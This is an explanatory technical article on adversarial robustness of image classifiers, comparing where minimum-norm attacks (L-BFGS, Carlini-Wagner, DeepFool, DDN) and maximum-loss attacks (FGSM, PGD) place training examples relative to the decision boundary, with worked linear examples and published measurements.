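# Where adversarial training examples lie relative to the decision boundary, and how this affects robustness

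## What does it mean for an adversarial example to lie near the decision boundary?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "plane". Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but in 2013 research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently showed that a small, deliberate change to an input can make a classifier err, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds it is called an attack. The standard defence is adversarial training, which generates new attacked pictures as the network learns and trains it to label them correctly.

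Some attacks search for the smallest change to an image that flips its label, so they stop close to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Others search for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit, which can leave the image well past the boundary or short of it. Papers use "distance" for at least three different measurements, so it is hard to discuss whether an example's position affects the trained network without first defining "close".

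### Scores, boundary and margin

A network computes one number per class, called a logit, for each input x and predicts the class with the highest logit. An image from CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The network divides that space into regions, one or more per class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits are equal.

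*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the points where their logits are equal. With more than two classes, the definition must also require that no third class scores higher, as *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) does, because two classes can tie at a point where the network predicts a third.

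The logit margin of an input with true label y is the score of the true class minus the best score among the others:

m(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x)

It is positive when the network is right, zero on the boundary and negative when the network is wrong. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses the same quantity with the sign reversed, as a loss, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking the signs first.

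"Margin" on its own here means the smallest distance an input must move before the network misclassifies it. Ding and colleagues call that smallest movement the shortest successful perturbation. Unlike the logit margin, which is computed from the network's output, this margin is a distance in the space of images.

Length depends on the norm, so a distance means little unless the norm is stated. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture changes by 8 steps on its 0–255 scale, the L∞ length is 8/255, about 0.03, while the L2 length is about 1.74.

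For a linear classifier all of this has an exact answer. Take two input coordinates and two classes, and let the true class's score minus the other's be

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

Suppose a linear classifier with two classes has logit margin f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, where the margin is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. At the point (1, 1) the margin is 2, so the classifier is correct. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the distance to the boundary as |f| divided by the norm of the weight vector, using the dual of the norm chosen for the input. For L2 the divisor is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.76, 0.68), reached by moving perpendicular to the line. For L∞ the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 2/7, about 0.29, and the nearest boundary point is (5/7,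 5/7), reached by lowering both coordinates equally.

### The training objective and the two accuracies

Adversarial training needs a perturbation limit, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make, in a stated norm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole procedure into one formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

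Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the input, and L for the training loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. The attack searches for the inner maximum, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples it finds, with the loss averaged over the data. No attack on a deep network is sure to find the true inner maximum, so in practice training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out.

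This formula does not include the boundary. In the linear example, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−f)), which is 0.13 at the starting point, 0.69 on the boundary, and higher beyond it. An attacker maximizing the loss with an L∞ limit of 0.5 therefore goes to (0.5, 0.5), where f = −1.5 and the loss is 1.70, even though the boundary is only 0.29 from the starting point. With a limit of 0.1, the same attacker stops at (0.9, 0.9), before reaching the boundary.

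Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the finished network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense that Brau and colleagues give, is the share that it classifies correctly and for which no change within ε alters the answer. At ε = 0, the two are equal. Nobody can check every possible change to a picture, so papers mostly report the share that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack, and that share depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with an L∞ limit of 8 (out of 255) had 87.3% clean accuracy. At the same limit, its accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD, a repeated version of the single step), and 45.8% against twenty steps. Each accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the inputs on which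 an attack succeeds are not robust and some of the others may not be either, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains.

### Three things called distance

Write x′ = x + δ for the altered input. A claim that x′ is "close" may refer to any of these:

- the perturbation length ‖δ‖, which runs from the original input to the altered one;
- the logit margin m(x′), a difference of scores at the altered input;
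- the boundary distance of x′, meaning how far the altered input would have to move to reach the nearest tie.

Only the last describes where the example lies relative to the boundary in input space. The linear example shows how poor a substitute the others can be. Every row below starts from (1, 1), and lengths and distances are in L∞.

| Altered input | Perturbation length | Logit margin | Boundary distance | Prediction |
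|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.19 | right |
| (5/7, 5/7) | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | −1.5 | 0.21 | wrong |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.21 | right |

The shortest change leaves the input 0.19 from the boundary, almost as far as a change five times as long leaves it. The changes in the last two rows are equally long and leave the input equally far from the boundary, but on opposite sides.

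A short perturbation can thus fail to put an example near the boundary in two ways. It may stop before reaching the boundary, or it may be longer than needed to cross it. In the second case x′ is misclassified, so the straight line from x to x′ crosses the boundary at a point at least one margin away from x. The rest of the line connects that point to x′, so the boundary distance of x′ is at most the perturbation length minus the margin of x. For (0.5, 0.5) this bound is 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21, which is the exact distance in this case. The length of a successful perturbation therefore shows how close the example is to the boundary only when the margin of that input is known, and margins vary considerably between inputs.

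Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found both cases in one network, a 12-layer classifier trained to tell CIFAR-10 ships from planes. They searched directly for the nearest point where the two outputs tie and compared it with the result of the usual method, which minimises the loss for the wrong label within an L2 limit of 0.5. For one picture, the usual method produced an adversarial image 0.494 away, almost at the limit, while the nearest tie they found was 0.178 away. The line to the adversarial image had crossed the boundary long before its end. For another picture, the nearest tie they found was 2.14 away. If that really is the nearest, no change within the limit can flip the label, and every altered version stays at least 1.64 from the boundary. Their network took 200 wavelet coefficients (a compressed description of the picture) as input and reached only 84% test accuracy, so these distances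 should not be applied to other models, though the geometry would be the same.

The logit margin fails for a different reason. It has no fixed scale. Multiplying the linear example by ten, to 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 50, raises the logit margin at (1, 1) from 2 to 20 but leaves every prediction and distance unchanged. In a deep network, the ratio of logit margin to distance also varies between inputs. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance from the boundary. Brau and colleagues make the same point about standard networks, whose logit margin can be very large at an input and fall to zero within a tiny distance. According to *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), the logit margin does approximate a distance in the network's last internal layer, where the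 classifier is linear. Depending on the model, inputs ranked by their distance from the boundary in that layer may or may not keep the same order when ranked by distance in image space.

Dividing the logit margin by the local slope, as one does for a linear classifier, can underestimate the distance to the decision boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared a first-order estimate of this kind with the distances to boundary points they had computed. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for inputs very close to the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some of those further away. Moving each input along the slope's direction until its label changed gave a much better estimate, averaging 1.06 times the distance to the nearest boundary point, but 7% of inputs left the range of valid images before the label changed.

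An adversarial example that lies exactly on the boundary may still be far from the boundary point nearest to the original picture. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, Paiton and colleagues searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distances from the picture to these points grew slowly and smoothly. Two attacks could therefore reach the boundary with perturbations of nearly equal length and still produce quite different training pictures.

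### Why the margin of a deep network is an estimate

The linear formula works because the boundary is flat. A network built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero) is linear only in patches, and the number of possible patches grows exponentially with the number of units. Deciding whether any input within a given radius changes the label is NP-complete for such networks, so no known method does it efficiently in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that an exact solver of the time could take hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden units. It also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the L1 margin (measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the input) to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n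 is the number of neurons.

One can bound the margin of x from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the margin cannot exceed the distance from x to a misclassified point x′. A failed attack gives no bound, since a misclassified point may still lie nearby in a direction the attack never tried.

A lower bound on the margin requires a proof that the label stays the same for every input within some radius. One kind of proof uses a Lipschitz constant L, which caps how fast the scores can change as the input moves. Brau and colleagues give the resulting safe radius for the L2 norm as m(x) / (L√2). In the linear example, f is a single score difference that changes by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance, so the √2 drops out and the radius is 2/5, exactly the margin. For an ordinary deep network, the easy way to get L is to multiply the constants of all the layers, but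 the product is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is close to zero. Weng and colleagues instead used two straight lines to bound each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and carried those bounds through to the output. On small networks, their proven radii came within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact margin.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example almost exactly for a very small network, which had three layers of 24 units and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. They started with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. An exact solver then checked whether any adversarial example existed within a radius between the two, and they repeated this until the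 bounds were 0.001 apart. Under L∞ the solver finished on 38 of 90 trials, in which the attack's average length was 0.042 and the average proven minimum was 0.038. The attack did well on average, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and it was impossible to tell which cases from the attack alone.

Newer verifiers tighten both the upper and lower bounds. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) does this for the worst case within a given perturbation limit on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and its upper bounds are markedly tighter than PGD's. But for networks of the size usually trained adversarially, the margin reported in most papers is the length of the shortest successful perturbation an attack found. The boundary distance of an altered input is no easier to measure, since it takes a second search of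 the same kind, from x′ back across the boundary.

Some published "margins" are even looser estimates of the true margin. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists one that averages the distance to a label change over ten random directions, and others that measure how far one training image must move towards another before the label changes. Both kinds measure distances to real boundary crossings, so neither can be smaller than the true margin. But networks tolerate random noise far better than attacks, so an average over random directions can be much larger than the true margin.

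## How do L-BFGS, Carlini-Wagner and PGD choose where an example ends up?

Where an adversarial example ends up depends on what the attack optimises and when it stops searching. L-BFGS, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and DDN are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. FGSM and PGD are maximum-loss attacks, which look for the highest loss within the perturbation limit ε.

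The difference is easy to compute for the linear classifier from the previous section, whose logit margin is f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The starting point is (1, 1), and lengths in this section are L2 unless another norm is named. Because the gradient of f is the same everywhere, every attack moves from the starting point along the same straight line, and the attacks differ only in how far they go. After a distance t the logit margin is 2 − 5t, so the line crosses the boundary at t = 0.4, at the point (0.76, 0.68).

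### L-BFGS

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set out the problem that later minimum-norm attacks also try to solve. Given an image x and a chosen wrong label l, find the shortest change r such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The pixel condition is called a box constraint, and optimisers can handle it directly. The label condition is harder, because it either holds or fails and so has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

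minimise c·‖r‖ + L(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

L is the cross-entropy for the wrong label l, which is small when the network gives l a high probability. The constant c sets the weight of the perturbation's length relative to the loss, and an outer search tries different values of c. The attack is named after its optimiser, L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a general-purpose method that accepts box constraints.

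Because c multiplies the length of the change, a smaller c allows a longer change, and the shortest successful change should come from the largest c that still works. Szegedy and colleagues, however, describe searching for the minimum c that produces the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the same search as looking for the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

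On the linear example, the penalised objective after a distance t is c·t + log(1 + e^(2−5t)), and its minimum moves as c changes:

| c | Distance travelled | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.28 short of the boundary |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | on the boundary |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.08 beyond |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.28 beyond |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.78 beyond |

The cross-entropy term keeps falling beyond the boundary, so any c below 2.5 carries the example past it. Only the search over c brings the example back, and how close it lands to the boundary depends on how fine that search is. A search that started at 4 and halved c until the label changed would accept c = 2 and leave the example 0.08 past the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues note that the penalty method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). A deep network's loss is not convex, so the attack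 gives an approximation even with a perfect search.

### Carlini-Wagner

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but changed the loss. They compared seven candidates and chose one that goes flat once the attack has succeeded. In its untargeted form, where any wrong label will do, and in the notation of the previous section, their L2 attack is:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·max(m(x′), −κ)

With κ = 0, the second term equals the logit margin while the network classifies the example correctly, and is zero once the example is misclassified. This shape, a slope followed by a flat stretch, is called a hinge. Past the boundary, only the squared length still has a slope, and reducing it moves the example back towards x.

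For the linear example, the objective is t² + c·max(2 − 5t, 0). Before the boundary at t = 0.4, its slope is 2t − 5c, so the minimum is at t = 2.5c when that is less than 0.4. With c = 0.1, the attack stops at 0.25, 0.15 short of the boundary. At c = 0.16 it reaches the boundary, and every larger c gives the same end point. The search therefore only has to find a large enough c, unlike with L-BFGS, where each c gave a different end point.

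The value of c needed to reach the decision boundary differs from image to image. For a linear classifier it is 2m(x)/‖w‖², where m(x) is the logit margin and ‖w‖, the norm of the weight vector, is the slope. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST and found best values of c from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for c separately on each image. In their comparison of losses, they used 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser (a common variant of gradient descent).

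Carlini and Wagner use the smallest c that succeeds. Any larger value would work as well on a linear classifier, but on a deep network a large c makes the hinge term dominate the length term in the first steps, and the descent can then settle on a more distant part of the boundary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but gave longer changes. The smallest successful c gave a change within 5% of the shortest found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

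In the same comparison, cross-entropy found an adversarial example every time on MNIST, but for randomly chosen target labels its changes were about a quarter longer on average than the hinge's. To explain this, Carlini and Wagner argue that a fixed c works well only if the length term and the loss term stay in proportion along the whole path. In the linear example, the slope of the cross-entropy term drops from 4.4 at the start to 2.5 at the boundary, while the hinge's slope stays at 5. Deep networks behave somewhat like the linear example, in that the target's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

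Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w. The pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any value of w, so they need no separate constraint to keep it valid.

Carlini and Wagner's original attack targets a chosen wrong label t, and its hinge term compares the score of t with the highest score among the other classes. When there are more than two classes, the runner-up to t may be a third class, in which case the example lies on a tie between two wrong labels, outside the true class's region. Even when the runner-up is the true class, the tie may be much farther from the original input than the nearest boundary point is. On MNIST, the hardest target label required changes about three times as large as the easiest did. Saying that an example is "on the boundary" is therefore a weaker claim for a targeted attack with a random target than for an untargeted one.

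The confidence parameter κ sets where the hinge becomes flat. With κ = 1, the term keeps falling until the logit margin reaches −1. In the linear example this happens at t = 0.6, so the attack stops 0.2 beyond the boundary, and c must now be at least 0.24. Because κ is measured in logits, the distance it adds depends on the network's slope. If all the logits were ten times larger, κ = 1 would add only 0.02.

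Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 for their main attacks and proposed using high-confidence examples to test whether an example made on one network also fools another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that with κ = 0, a slight further change may restore the original label. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers for storage is one such change, and it can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.11 in L2. Carlini and Wagner round their finished examples, and if one no longer fools the network, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. Software versions of the attack treat κ as a condition for success. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a version whose binary search looks for the smallest c at which the wrong class leads by at least κ.

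### DeepFool and DDN

DeepFool has no penalty constant. At the current point xᵢ, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the classifier with its linear approximation and jump to the nearest point where that approximation reaches zero:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

With several classes, the algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class and steps towards the closest one. It then linearises again at the new point and repeats until the label changes. Because the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, the algorithm finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%. In the linear example, the first step lands exactly on the boundary at t = 0.4, and the extension moves the point to t = 0.408, which is 0.008 past the boundary.

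Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare DeepFool to Newton's method for finding the zero of a function, and say that it is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, explain that this is because each step moves towards the boundary from where the last one ended, with no preference for points close to the original image. Later steps do not correct an early step in a poor direction.

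DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, came from Rony and colleagues, who wanted a minimum-norm attack fast enough to use in training. It separates the question of which way to move from the question of how far. The attack keeps a radius ρ, initially 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current point, rescale it to a set step length, and add it to the perturbation.
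2. Multiply ρ by 0.95 if the current point already has a wrong label, and by 1.05 if it does not.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ρ and clip the pixels to their valid range.

After a fixed number of iterations, DDN returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label. The first step rescales the gradient because no single learning rate suits the raw one. When the network is almost certain of the right label, the cross-entropy loss starts near zero and can grow by several orders of magnitude during the attack. The loss also has no upper limit, but it can't outweigh a length penalty because DDN doesn't use one. DDN increases or decreases ρ based only on the predicted label.

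On the linear example, the direction is right from the start and only the radius changes. The radius rises to 1.05, shrinks over 18 iterations to 0.417, and then drops to 0.396, where the classifier is right again. After that, it mostly alternates between growing and shrinking. Each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful radii fall slowly, from 0.417 to 0.416 to 0.415. After 100 iterations, the smallest successful radius is 0.4002.

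During training, a DDN example can still fall short of the boundary, because Rony and colleagues limit the size of its perturbation. If an image is farther from the boundary than this limit, the model classifies the resulting example correctly.

### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear model that computes a weighted sum w·x. If the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the largest possible increase comes from moving every coordinate by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then grows by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In an image with thousands of coordinates, many tiny changes can add up to a large one. They applied the same reasoning to a linear approximation of a network's loss, which gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

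x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method takes one step of fixed size, without checking the label before or after. For logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, this step is exactly the change within the L∞ box that increases the loss most. For a deep network, it only approximates that change, using the gradient at x. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with ε = 0.25, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same step size therefore moved most of the digits well past the decision boundary but left about a tenth of them on the correct side.

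PGD repeats a smaller version of the step. As Mądry and colleagues define it, each iteration is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ limit this means clipping each coordinate's change to the range from −ε to ε. The attack starts from a random point in the region and takes a fixed number of steps. In training, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of 2 for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

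For an L2 limit, each PGD step follows the gradient, rescaled to length α, instead of its sign. On the linear example with ε = 1 and α = 0.25, PGD from (1, 1) reaches t = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The label changes at the second step, but PGD continues for the remaining two (early-stopped PGD would halt at the second step or soon after). It ends at (0.4, 0.2), which is 0.6 beyond the boundary. With ε = 0.25 it ends at (0.85, 0.80), which is 0.15 short of the boundary, and further steps change nothing because the projection returns the point to the same place each time. L2 versions of FGSM reach each end point in a single step.

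On a linear classifier, the signed distance past the boundary is ε minus the margin. When the whole training set shares one ε, the images nearest the boundary produce the examples furthest beyond it, and images whose margin exceeds ε produce examples that never reach it. A minimum-norm attack instead varies the perturbation length from image to image, so that all the examples end in about the same place relative to the boundary.

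Different types of attack can use the same loss, and so share a name. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with attacks they label "CW", but these use PGD to minimise Carlini and Wagner's loss within ε, with no penalty on the length of the perturbation. Because the loss is a hinge, its gradient is zero once the logit margin falls below −κ, so the point stops moving even if ε would allow it to go further. With κ = 0, the example stays within about a step of where it first crossed the boundary. With κ = 50, which Mądry and colleagues also tried, the margin has to fall so far that the point will usually reach the ε limit first.

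### Step size, iteration count and curved boundaries

PGD can leave some coordinates short of the limit when the number of steps is small. In the MNIST setting, a coordinate that starts 0.3 above its original value and has to end 0.3 below it must travel 0.6, but 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4. If the random starts are uniform, the gradient keeps its sign throughout and the pixel range does not interfere, a third of the coordinates would stop before reaching the limit, compared with an eighth in the CIFAR-10 setting. The L∞ length of the perturbation would still equal ε, because it is the largest change to any coordinate.

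In L2 a random start has a similar effect. In the linear example, again with ε = 1 and α = 0.25 but ignoring the pixel range, a run might start 0.8 to one side of (1, 1), parallel to the boundary. After three steps the point has reached the edge of the allowed region and is 0.28 beyond the boundary. Further steps move it along the edge towards (0.4, 0.2). It is 0.54 beyond the boundary after seven steps and approaches 0.6 only gradually. Two runs with the same ε can therefore end at different depths solely because they take different numbers of steps.

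On real networks, separate PGD runs also end in different places. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image were close together, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Equal losses also do not imply equal distances to the boundary, for the same reason that equal logit margins do not.

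PGD can also fail to move an example at all. Croce and Hein point out that scaling up the logits shrinks the cross-entropy gradient towards zero on a correctly classified input, without changing the predictions or the boundary. If the gradient is rounded to zero, its sign is also zero, and the example stays at its random start. It would then be on the correct side of the boundary only because of rounding.

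Carlini-Wagner produces longer perturbations when it has too few iterations, because it has to tune c and minimise the objective for each value of c. When Rony and colleagues limited it to 100 iterations on ImageNet, the average perturbation was at least twice as long as with the full search. DDN is less sensitive to the iteration count, since its 5% adjustment determines how precisely it can locate the boundary and more iterations refine the result.

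When the boundary is curved, DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point, and more iterations may not correct the error. For example, let the logit margin be g(x) = 1 − x₁ − x₂², whose boundary is a parabola, and start at (0, 0). The gradient there points along the x₁ axis, so DeepFool steps to (1, 0), a distance of 1. This point is on the boundary, and the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest one must. But the nearest boundary points are (0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, −0.71), which are 0.87 away.

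PGD can fail on the same classifier. With ε = 0.9 and no random start, the attack follows the axis to (0.9, 0), where the classifier is still right, even though some points within the limit are misclassified. If it starts slightly off the axis and takes small enough steps, the point moves along the edge of the allowed region to about (0.5, 0.75), or to its mirror image, where g is −0.06 and the label has changed. Such exact symmetry is unlikely in a trained network, but similar local minima are common enough that Carlini and Wagner also recommend several random starting points for their attack.

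Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested whether DeepFool's perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network were too long or pointed away from the nearest boundary point. They first shortened the perturbations gradually. A perturbation that ends exactly on the boundary should stop working as soon as it is shortened, but the success rate fell sharply only at around 90% of the full length, so DeepFool had typically overshot the boundary by more than its deliberate 2% extension. The perturbations also often differed in direction from the perpendicular to the boundary at the point where they crossed it. Shortening such a perturbation puts the example on the boundary, but not at the point nearest the image. The paper also proves that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary of a two-class network if the network's gradient changes slowly enough and the boundary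 is close, but it does not prove that they reach the nearest point.

Several later attacks correct these errors by continuing after the first success. Croce and Hein's FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) biases each step towards the original image, moves a tenth of the way back to it after every success, and finishes with a short search along the line to it. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, which extends DDN's growing and shrinking radius to other norms and makes the adjustments smaller over time. SuperDeepFool alternates DeepFool with a projection that turns the perturbation closer to perpendicular to the boundary. The attack in *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) reaches the boundary quickly, then shortens the perturbation while moving along the boundary.

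The table gives the position to expect when each attack's optimisation works as intended.

| Attack | Objective | Stopping rule | Expected position |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Short change plus low cross-entropy for a chosen wrong label, weighted by c | End of the search over c | On the boundary or past it, depending on how finely the search sets c |
| DeepFool | Shortest step to the linearised boundary, repeated | First label change, then a 2% extension | Just past a boundary point that may not be the nearest |
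| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Short change plus a hinge on the logit margin, weighted by c | Set number of steps for each c, then the smallest c that succeeds | On the boundary |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ > 0 | The same, with the hinge going flat at −κ | The same | Past the boundary, at a logit margin of −κ |
| DDN | High cross-entropy at a radius that shrinks after success and grows after failure | Set number of iterations, then the shortest success | Just past the boundary, or short of it if a cap on length intervenes |
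| FGSM | Highest linearised loss within ε | One step | At the limit, on either side of the boundary |
| PGD | Highest loss within ε | Set number of steps | At or near the limit: past the boundary where the margin is well below ε, short of it where the margin exceeds ε |

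## How far from the boundary do the generated examples fall in practice?

The positions in the table above hold when an attack's optimisation succeeds. On real networks it often succeeds only partly, depending on how many steps the attack takes and how robust the network already is. Most published measurements are of perturbation length, which can be calculated from any attack's output without extra work. A few researchers have also examined the boundary around the altered image.

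### How short minimum-norm perturbations are

Rony and colleagues ran untargeted Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and DDN attacks against undefended networks, using 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran Carlini-Wagner at three settings: a full search over nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each, a shorter search over four values with 25 steps each, and a single fixed value with 100 steps. The table gives the mean L2 length of the perturbations, with the median in brackets, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

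| Attack and budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 1.40 (1.41) | 0.154 (0.145) | 0.47 (0.40) |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 | 1.74 (1.74) | 0.192 (0.154) | 1.58 (1.34) |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | 1.59 (1.64) | 0.173 (0.162) | 0.99 (0.96) |
| DeepFool, up to 100 | 1.97 (2.29) | 0.180 (0.150) | 0.38 (0.27) |
| DDN, 100 | 1.46 (1.45) | 0.150 (0.133) | 0.38 (0.32) |
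| DDN, 1,000 | 1.42 (1.43) | 0.148 (0.132) | 0.36 (0.32) |

The means leave out images on which an attack failed, while the medians count each failure as a very long perturbation. This matters mainly for DeepFool on MNIST, where it failed on a quarter of the digits.

With the full search, Carlini-Wagner finds short perturbations, with a median L2 length on CIFAR-10 of 0.145, about a twelfth of the 1.74 produced by changing every colour value by 8/255. But the full search took more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images, and adversarial training has to attack every batch. With four searches of 25 steps, the mean length on ImageNet rose from 0.47 to 1.58, even though Rony and colleagues had tuned the step size and the starting c for the small budget. A "minimum-norm" attack that is fast enough for training may therefore be far from minimal. On CIFAR-10, the same reduction in steps raised the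 mean by 25% but the median by only 6%, so most of the extra length came from a minority of images. DDN's mean length on CIFAR-10, by contrast, grew by less than 2% when it used 100 iterations instead of 1,000.

DDN's mean perturbation length on ImageNet was 0.36, so the low-compute Carlini-Wagner perturbations were, on average, at least 1.2 longer than the margin. The Carlini-Wagner examples may still have ended just across the boundary, at a point far from the original image.

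These networks were undefended, whereas an attack used in training is run on a network that is becoming robust. Rony and colleagues also attacked the networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD, and kept the shortest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image. On MNIST these averaged 1.69, against 2.08 for the full Carlini-Wagner search alone and 4.96 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 0.66, 0.69 and 1.49. DeepFool had done well on two of the three undefended networks in the table, but on both PGD-trained networks its perturbations were on average more than twice as long as the shortest ones. It also did badly on another undefended CIFAR-10 network, where its perturbations averaged 0.51 and the shortest averaged 0.13.

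### How many PGD examples cross the boundary

For a maximum-loss attack, the perturbation length usually equals the limit ε, so it is a poor measure of where the example lies relative to the boundary. The share of examples that end on the wrong side is more useful. A PGD example is on the wrong side exactly when the network misclassifies it, so this share equals one minus robust accuracy, measured with the same attack, limit and images.

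The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 50.0% under seven-step PGD. Half of the PGD examples were therefore on the wrong side of the decision boundary, but 12.7% of the images had started there. If those images stayed on the wrong side, the attack moved 37.3% of all images across the boundary. That is 43% of the images that started on the right side, and the other 57% remained there.

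As adversarial training succeeds, more of its PGD examples stay on the correct side of the decision boundary. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) used L∞ PGD to attack two CIFAR-10 ResNet18 networks. The share of examples that crossed the boundary was 93% for the network with ordinary training (7% accuracy) and 43% for the one with L∞ adversarial training (57% accuracy). Early in training, almost every example is therefore past the boundary, but later many are not. These percentages come from test images, and accuracy is normally higher on training images, so even fewer examples would cross during training.

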